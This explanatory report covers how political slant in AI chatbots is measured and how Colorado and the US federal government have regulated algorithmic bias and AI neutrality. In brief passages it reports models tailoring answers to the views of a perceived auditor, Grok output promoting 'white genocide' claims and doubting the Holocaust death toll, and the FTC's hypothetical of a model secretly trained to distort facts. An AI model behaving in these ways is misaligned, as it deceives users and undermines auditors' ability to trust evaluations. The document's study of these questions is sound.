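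Balanced answers did not satisfy everyone. Compared with answers entirely on their side, approval fell by up to 26% among conservatives, on abortion, and up to 14% among liberals, on moving police funding to social services. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But only 4% of ratings for balanced answers were very low, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided answers. Emotionally or politically charged prompts also reduced approval, so results from neutral questions may overstate approval in heated conversations.

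Westwood, Grimmer and Hall caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria for judging a model, since people can see a false answer as neutral or a true one as biased. In February 2024, Gemini declined to choose when a user asked whether Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Hall also told Harrison that a neutral tone may reinforce the status quo, which will alienate some users who want change.

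### A newspaper test and its critics

In The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study to six newer models. A reporter, rather than members of the public, judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

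| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave one purely right-leaning answer. Even Arya, which the right-wing network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, leaned left far more often than right. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave more wholly left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

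These figures depend heavily on how Schaul asked the questions. Answers could be no longer than 30 words, which left little room for a second argument. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models. With Schaul's instructions, the results were similar to the Post's. The critic then removed the word limit, and after that all the other instructions, such as to write at a ninth-grade level. The last version also left out questions where one answer was a fringe position, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. It kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning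 one.

| Left-leaning arguments only | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No added instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No added instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

An answer can present both sides and still favour one, so the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers more strictly. On the questions that remained, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. GPT-5.5 failed to seriously consider right-leaning arguments in 21% of its answers, and Claude in none. The Post's method therefore exaggerated how one-sided the models were, but the critique supports the newspaper's finding that GPT-5.5 leaned left and that Claude was more balanced.

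The critique also has implications for the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, which used the same instructions as Schaul but allowed longer answers. One instruction was "Do not give the essay a title", and the critic suspects that the word "essay" led models to argue for one side, although the difference was within the margin of error. But the instructions can't explain the whole slant, because Stray added almost no instructions to the default prompts and still found that GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased liberals more.

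Models may also tailor their answers to the person they infer is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes a test with 30 of the most partisan questions from an American opinion survey. Before answering, each model had to predict which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the prompt gave no information about that person, the models tended to predict that they wanted a Democratic answer. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, but if this one is correct, an audit partly measures how models tailor their answers to what the auditor seems to want. A conservative who makes their politics obvious might then get quite different answers from the ones the auditor saw.

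Results vary most for Grok. In May 2026 the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right (News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026)). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that, of seven chatbots, only Grok had changed much with the politics of Washington.

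The tests used different questions and different versions of Grok, but Stray's data suggest another reason for the disagreement. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and transgender athletes. Across all 20 issues, the differences almost cancelled out. A model's average slant can therefore be close to zero even if both parties object to some of its answers. The choice of topics in a test can also make the same model look left-wing or right-wing.

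### How the companies grade themselves

Surveys of thousands of people are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so companies use other models to do the grading. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics. The five range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

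A version of GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a good reason

o3 had the worst bias score, at 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the older models. Charged liberal questions biased answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure mostly reflects how seldom people ask ChatGPT about politics, because the total includes responses on everything else, such as recipes and code.

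Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. One pair might ask for a persuasive essay arguing that the Democrats have the better healthcare policy, and for the same essay about the Republicans. Another Claude model grades each pair by comparing the two responses.

A pair of essays scores high for even-handedness if both are equally thorough and well supported, and the model is equally willing to argue each side. It scores low if, for example, the model writes three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats and a few bullet points for the Republicans. Two other measures record whether the model acknowledges counterarguments and whether it refuses a request.

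The even-handedness score would miss some faults in this pair. Two equally misleading essays could score well, because the grader compares them with each other and not with an independent source. The score also doesn't measure how the model would answer if asked which party has the better policy. A model could argue skilfully for either side on request and still favour the Democrats when it hasn't been assigned a side.

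| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely even. It tested Claude with its usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation), which had recently gained instructions on political balance. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic also trains Claude for balance by rewarding responses that fit certain character traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal.

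Grok's score is striking because Hall's readers rated Grok the most left-leaning major model at about the same time. The two studies may have tested different versions. Both results could also be right, since Hall tested what models write by default and Anthropic mostly tested whether they treat opposing requests alike. By late 2025 Anthropic was publishing all three of its measures in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.5. Readers of such a card need to know which kind of balance the numbers describe.

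Graders can disagree too. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a GPT-5 grader sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while the Claude grader failed them. But overall, the two models gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

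Models can give similar ratings of political bias without matching the public's view. Hall reports that models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He also objects that the public is unlikely to trust ratings that companies give their own products. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with a grader of their choice. This partly answers the objection about trust, but it doesn't resolve the difference between models' ratings and the public's.

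### Simulated readers are too easy to please

Models can misjudge what people will find biased, as a study of news headlines shows. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They chose the headlines that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test.

In the first study, the model could only swap emotional words for milder ones. In the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". In the second study, the model could rephrase the whole headline in a more conservative style, and it described Trump's order as "viewed as permitting discrimination".

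Each study had 176 conservative participants. Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini simulate each participant, using that person's age, sex, race and attitudes. The table shows how much the rewritten headlines changed real and simulated conservatives' ratings on seven-point scales.

| Change in rating | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Rephrasing: people | Rephrasing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
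| Biased against conservatives | -0.09 (not significant) | -0.44 | -0.34 | -0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | -0.01 (not significant) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Milder wording had no detectable effect on real conservatives, but conservatives simulated by a model responded on every measure, as did those simulated by five other models. A company that relied on simulated readers would have concluded that the fix worked.

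Rephrasing helped with real conservatives, though by less than half a point. The 172 liberals in the second study trusted the rephrased headlines slightly more (by 0.16 points) and saw no more bias against their side, although three of the six models had predicted that liberals would react badly. Among real participants, rephrasing worked best on those who distrusted the media. How closely people identified with their political group made no difference, although the models had predicted the strongest effects among those who identified most closely.

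The more effective fix also changed the meaning more. When other conservatives compared the original and rephrased headlines, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the fix that used milder words. Saying that others view an order as permitting discrimination is a weaker claim than saying that it does. Some of the added trust may therefore have come from removing an accusation that conservatives rejected, and the columnist who made it might well object.

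People also notice slant more easily when they can compare versions. A separate group of 100 conservatives saw the original and milder headlines side by side and rated the milder ones 3.7 points less biased on a 100-point scale. Participants who saw only one version of each headline noticed no difference. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's readers also compared answers in pairs, so they may have detected differences that a person chatting with a single model would miss.

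### Neutral assistants may get too much credit

Greater trust in an assistant is an improvement only if the assistant is trustworthy. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with help from partisan or neutral versions of GPT-4o. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias in their evaluations than those with a neutral one. The benefits were larger when the assistant's politics opposed their own. Yet participants trusted the partisan assistants less than their performance justified and overrated the neutral ones.

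One plausible reason is that people check an assistant's claims more carefully when they can see that it has an agenda. This does not make hidden slant harmless. In the University of Washington experiment, people who used a biased version of ChatGPT moved towards its position. Changing opinions is a different outcome from judging information well, so a partisan assistant might improve someone's thinking on one task and shift their opinions on another.

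The trials also tested a compromise in which participants had two assistants, with biases on either side of their own views. With both assistants, the gap between how well they worked and how well participants thought they worked disappeared. The balanced answers in Stray's experiment also gave each side its own paragraph, but both paragraphs came from a single model. A company that offered two openly partisan assistants would not have to present itself as neutral, but it would still have to choose which two to offer.

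### Does less slant mean more legitimacy?

Reducing perceived slant probably removes one reason for Republicans to reject a chatbot, without losing much support among Democrats. That isn't enough to show that people see these fixes as legitimate. The studies measured whether people approved of an answer, trusted it or would use the model again, not whether they thought a company should be the one to decide how its chatbot answers political questions.

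The readers in the two largest studies also didn't know whose model they were judging. Outside an experiment they would know, and the company's reputation may affect their judgement more than the model's wording does. Grok is popularly associated with the right, yet readers who did not see its name rated it the most left-leaning. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT became less persuasive when participants read that it was biased against their party. Companies had been publishing evidence of their models' balance for months before Westwood's lab surveyed Americans in March 2026, but Westwood told Schaul that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral.

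Balanced answers also depend on an earlier decision about which questions have two sides. Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, was the only one to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory. The LessWrong critic excluded that question as too extreme to be a fair test, using a threshold of 30% support within each party. Under that rule, a position qualifies for a balanced answer once enough members of a party hold it, whatever its merits. A company could instead rely on experts or its own principles, but people who disagreed could reasonably ask who gave it that authority. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, according to its *Intellectual freedom by design*. Participants can advise the company, but it still decides which questions get balanced answers.

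## Why was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination cut back?

In 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205), the first broad American law requiring companies to guard against discrimination when software helps decide who gets a job or a loan. In May 2026, before its requirements took effect, the legislature replaced it with a much narrower law, SB 26-189. Partisanship alone does not explain the change. The Trump administration had attacked the 2024 law as discrimination in disguise, but Colorado's Democratic governor had doubts from the day he signed it, and businesses objected to the cost.

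### What the two laws require

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions in areas such as education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. It required both developers, who build or sell these systems, and deployers, such as employers and banks, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

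Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company that completed a list of tasks was presumed to have taken reasonable care. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, could still try to show that the company had been careless. A developer had to give deployers the information they needed to assess the system, publish a summary of how it managed the risks, and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment, review each system every year and report any discrimination it found.

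The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours a person or group because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, so it covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It exempted systems used only to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the duties to inform people and drops most of the duties to look for discrimination.

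| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Not required |
| Risk programme, impact assessment, yearly review | Required | Not required |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Required |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
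| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Exemption for increasing diversity | Yes | None, because the law no longer defines algorithmic discrimination |

If an employer's hiring tool selected applicants from group A more often than those from group B, the 2024 law would have required the employer to check each year whether the tool was discriminating, and that check would probably have revealed the gap. Under the 2026 law, a rejected applicant from group B can learn what part the tool played, correct mistakes in the data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but the employer does not have to compare the groups.

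That applicant can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws. SB 26-189 confirms that both the employer and the tool's developer can be liable, each in proportion to its fault. It also voids contracts that would shift one company's liability to the other. But the applicant would first need some sign of a pattern, and an explanation of a single decision does not show how often the tool selects each group.

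### Two years of doubts and delays

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). Within weeks, Polis and two fellow Democrats, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Robert Rodriguez, the senator who had introduced the bill, announced that they wanted to revise it.

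The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and four other leading Colorado Democrats asked the legislature to postpone it until January 2027. Attempts to amend it failed in that year's regular session and again in an August special session, when legislators agreed only to delay it until 30 June 2026.

Federal pressure grew that December, when President Trump signed an executive order that criticised the Colorado law by name. The order also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). In March 2026 Polis released a proposal that replaced bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk with notices to the public. His office said the proposal had broad support from both industry and consumer advocates (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado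 AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

Musk's xAI sued Weiser on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Colorado did not oppose the department's entry. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement, as all the parties had asked. Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

### The federal order on disparate impact

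The Justice Department was following a policy Trump had set a year before. In an executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, he argued that disparate-impact liability itself leads to discrimination. By this reasoning, employers who can be sued over unequal results will protect themselves by balancing their hiring by race, and so will treat individuals differently because of their group.

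The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to examine whether state laws that impose this liability conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

A president cannot repeal disparate-impact law by executive order, because Congress wrote it into the main federal statute on employment discrimination in 1991. Private citizens can still sue over disparate impact under that statute. An instruction to federal agencies also does not bind states, so Colorado could have enforced a rule that the federal government had largely stopped enforcing, unless a court struck it down.

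### Does preventing unequal results force companies to discriminate?

The Justice Department (2026) argues that SB 24-205 violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional limit on how states may treat people differently by race or sex. According to Cooper and colleagues, the department says the law compelled discrimination by making companies prevent disparate impact and authorised it through the exemption for diversity.

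The argument about compulsion starts with an employer that can't be sure a court would accept its tool as job-related. The employer must deal with that risk before any court has ruled, and the penalty, according to xAI's complaint, is $20,000 per violation. Its safest course may be to adjust the scores until both groups do equally well. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department predicts that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". If the state pushes employers into using different cutoffs by race, it shares responsibility for the resulting disparate treatment. Courts allow a state to classify people by race only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means.

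The state has not yet filed an answer in court, but the law's supporters have a substantial case. State representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor, said in Government Technology's *Lawsuit Targets Colorado’s AI Law as Its Successor Is Drafted* that the law's whole point was to prevent discrimination. She also argued that an AI system could discriminate against thousands of applicants in the time a human manager would take to discriminate against a handful. Software can also discriminate without anyone intending it. An applicant who loses a job because of a misleading postcode is harmed whether or not anyone meant it, and a law that covered only deliberate discrimination would offer that applicant little protection.

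Supporters can also use the text of SB 24-205 to answer the objection about compulsion. The law covered only "unlawful" impact, which suggests that a tool with a good business justification would have been acceptable. The tasks it listed concerned how carefully a company managed its systems, and none set a target for the impact ratio. An employer could also reduce a gap without using anyone's race, for instance by dropping an irrelevant requirement like the one in *Griggs*.

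Both sides could cite *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a 2015 housing case. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims but warned that liability based on statistics alone could push people into using racial quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. The strength of a constitutional challenge to SB 24-205 would therefore depend largely on whether the law's safeguards could stop employers worried about liability from simply equalizing results across groups.

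The department's two arguments also differ in how much law they put at risk. If pressure to avoid unequal results is enough to make a law unconstitutional, much of federal disparate-impact law is at risk too. The argument against the exemption is much narrower, because a court could strike out the exemption and leave the duty of care in place.

### Is an AI system's output protected speech?

xAI makes a free-speech claim as well. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argues that Grok's output is speech, and that the law would force it to change that speech to fit Colorado's views on racial justice. Grok falls under the law, xAI says, because recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. To comply, xAI might have to retrain the model or otherwise neutralise perceived bias, and it contends that each such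 change would alter what Grok says, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*.

A state generally may not favour one opinion over another, and xAI argues that Colorado did so by forbidding some unequal results while exempting those that increase diversity. This argument is strongest for a general chatbot, because a developer who retrains Grok to avoid bias in hiring may also change how it answers ordinary questions about race.

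The free speech argument is weaker for a tool that only scores applicants. An employer who rejects someone because of a score has made a hiring decision, and the government may regulate such decisions even when they involve words. The Supreme Court used a similar example in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). It said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a law about speech.

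xAI's other claims have little to do with race or politics. The company says that key terms in SB 24-205 were too vague, and that Colorado was regulating work done entirely in other states. A company could object on those grounds to a state law on almost any subject.

### The exemption and the experiments

The dispute over the exemption resembles the split in Lima and colleagues' hiring experiment, where liberals saw a large difference between affirmative and discriminatory algorithms but conservatives did not. Like those conservatives, the Justice Department treats an exemption for diversity as permission to discriminate, whereas Colorado's legislators treated efforts to increase diversity as fundamentally different from discrimination. But even the most liberal participants thought equal treatment was fairer, so the exemption may not have been especially popular among Democrats either.

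The exemption was also narrower than the practice tested in the experiment, where an algorithm favoured marginalised applicants when recommending whom to interview. Colorado's clause referred to expanding the applicant pool, so it would probably have covered a tool that showed a job advertisement to more women, but not one that raised women's scores after they had applied. Opponents can reply that a man who never sees the advertisement has also lost a chance because of his sex.

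Few people would learn of this distinction from the public argument. The Justice Department's press release describes a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms", and neither it nor the introduction to xAI's complaint mentions applicant pools. Someone who read only these could easily picture an affirmative algorithm that decides who gets the job. Lima and colleagues' results may therefore be better at predicting reactions to the opponents' description of the exemption than reactions to the clause itself.

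### How much of the retreat was partisan?

The federal attack was openly partisan in tone. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The bill's nine sponsors were all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The votes were less partisan. In 2024, the final version of the original law passed the state Senate by 28 to 7. Republicans held 12 of the 35 seats, so at least five of them must have voted for it. It passed the House by 41 to 22, where Republicans held 19 seats, so at least three Democrats must have voted against it. SB 26-189, which rewrote the law, passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez, who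 had introduced the original law, led the rewrite, and the Republican senators Barbara Kirkmeyer and Cleave Simpson were among the co-sponsors.

The two parties may have had different reasons for these lopsided votes. Some Democrats may have preferred the original law but settled for what they could still get, while Republicans may have backed the rewrite because it regulated less. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, regretted the loss of "important safety and testing requirements" in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The sponsors said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that the rewrite protects consumers without overburdening business.

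The timing is better evidence than the votes of why the law was cut back. Polis and Weiser already wanted to revise it seven months before Trump returned to office, and Polis proposed dropping the audits a month before xAI sued. The lawsuit therefore can't have started the retreat, and Titone told Government Technology that it was irrelevant to the new bill. It may still have discouraged Democrats from fighting for the duty of care in the last weeks of the session. Trump's December order came before Polis's proposal, so federal pressure could have influenced the proposal.

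People in both parties are concerned about cost. The Justice Department warned in its complaint that the law would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups" (The Colorado Sun, 2026), and xAI quoted criticism of the law by Polis and Weiser, who had been expected to carry it out. Business groups also kept objecting after the diversity exemption was removed. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had not estimated the cost of complying with the new law.

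Industry, the governor and the federal government all pushed in the same direction, so this case alone cannot show how much each of them mattered. Polis was also an unusual Democrat on this subject because, according to EPIC, he had supported Republican efforts to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A state whose Democratic leaders firmly defended a similar law against a federal lawsuit would be a more telling case. Colorado does show that legislators from both parties can vote to remove a bias law's central duty. It shows much less about the public, because legislators' votes do not measure what voters think of the law or whether they would accept it.

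### The lawsuit and the new rules

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Weiser's office must adopt detailed rules by then. It filed a first draft in August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and issued a revised draft on 6 October. EPIC pressed for stronger rules at a hearing on 26 October, while Crenshaw asked by letter for at least twelve months to comply after the final version appears. Weiser's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the law to start on time, in *A view from DC*.

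The lawsuit remains open, and the court had not ruled on any of the constitutional claims by mid-November. Once the final rules are adopted, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. EPIC thinks the rewrite may have made some or all of the claims moot, since it removed many of the provisions xAI attacked. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a federal proposal that still singled out the repealed law.

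The judge's April order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the 2026 session. It bars Weiser from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. The order does not limit the pause to xAI, although Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting that company. Colorado's new law could therefore take effect in January and remain unenforced for months.

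## Can a government require politically neutral AI without taking a side?

The Trump administration has tried to make AI politically neutral through federal purchasing and regulation. The government can refuse to buy models it considers biased, and it can act against companies that deceive the public. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed to treat hidden ideological bias as deception. Both policies allow a company to keep a political slant if it tells users about it. But officials' examples of bias are overwhelmingly left-wing, and civil-liberties and free-market groups both object to letting the FTC decide which AI answers are ideological.

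### The July 2025 order

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

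The neutrality principle also forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. The order therefore lets vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A company could perhaps sell the government a model with openly progressive instructions, but the ban on manipulating answers in favour of dogmas has no such exception and might still rule it out.

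The order names no right-wing dogma. Parts of its definition of DEI, such as distorting facts about race or sex, would worry people in either party. But the definition also includes "incorporation" of concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism. A user who asks what researchers have found about unconscious bias needs an answer that discusses the concept, so truth-seeking could require something the order condemns as DEI. An agency could avoid this conflict by reading the definition narrowly, since it appears in the order's statement of purpose and not in its principles.

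Besides the images of popes and Vikings, the order gives two examples of biased AI. One model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races, and another said users should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

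Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes the policy as the inverse of the Biden administration's, which emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination, particularly in the government's use of AI. The Trump administration could therefore treat a vendor's work to meet those earlier priorities as ideology.

### What vendors must document

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued a memorandum on 11 December 2025 telling agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". It covers every language model that agencies buy, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it.

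| When | What agencies ask the vendor for |
|---|---|
| Every purchase | A policy on acceptable uses; a technical summary of the model, system or data; guides for users; a way for users to report answers that break the principles |
| If the agency wants more on training | Steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts; the kinds of output that filters block; any development abroad; changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one |
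| If it wants more on testing | Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics |
| If it wants more on controls | Tools for adding the agency's own instructions, comparing models or showing the sources of an answer |
| If the vendor did not develop the model | Any filters, prompts or further training the vendor added |

The item on other governments would cover changes that a company made to satisfy a state law such as Colorado's.

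OMB did not set a passing score or choose a test. This spares the government from writing an official definition of a neutral answer, but leaves each agency to decide how much slant is too much. The choice of test can change the result. Grok, for example, has looked left-wing, right-wing or balanced depending on who tested it and how.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put the principles into their purchasing policies. OMB told them to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to fix a violation. Under the July order, the vendor then pays for removing its model. OMB also said the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, would provide sample contract terms on AI transparency. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

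The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance states that compliance is mandatory and includes three templates for buyers. The office that needs the AI uses the first to choose how much information to demand. The second lists the documents vendors should submit, and the third provides contract wording. Buyers may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

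These rules rely heavily on what vendors say about their own products. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that OMB set no minimum level of detail, so vendors can submit generic answers. Companies can also tune their models to do well on popular tests. An earlier OMB memorandum requires independent evaluation of AI purchases, but M-26-04 does not repeat that requirement. Hickok also complains that reports of bias usually go to the vendor, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. OMB partly addressed this by telling agencies to create their own procedures for staff to report biased answers, but the public cannot see those reports.

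Existing contracts are a further weakness, because agencies must amend them only where practicable or before extending them. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency. Hickok's organisation and others warned OMB that using Grok violated the order, citing Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and output apparently casting doubt on the Holocaust death toll. By March 2026 the administration had expanded Grok's use instead of reassessing it.

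An administration that applied its principles evenly would examine Grok as readily as a model accused of left-wing bias. The September contract did not break the order, because the order's required terms apply only to contracts signed after OMB's guidance. But refusing to review Grok after specific complaints gives Democrats reason to doubt that the government will enforce neutrality against its allies.

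### When would hidden bias deceive consumers?

The FTC's proposal came from Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order that criticised Colorado's law. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Congress had already declined to block state regulation of AI, with the Senate voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such regulation from a bill. The order called for federal legislation to override conflicting state laws and gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

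On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC released its proposal as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the FTC, its commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it. Moriarty points out that none of the commissioners came from the opposition party. At the end of August, a month after the comment period closed, the official record still listed the statement as a proposal.

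Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them.

The FTC first argues that companies have told consumers, openly and by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow. Its evidence includes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". It concludes that consumers can reasonably expect truthful answers and, in words quoted by PYMNTS, have "no basis to believe" that a system is pursuing "undisclosed ideological objectives". The FTC accepts that users sometimes want something other than accuracy, such as entertainment, according to IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*.

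A company is likely to be deceiving users, even if its intentions are good, when it deliberately steers its system towards a goal they neither asked for nor would expect, and does not tell them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception, although a company may not mislead people about how often they happen.

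A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system aims to do. The notice has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts.

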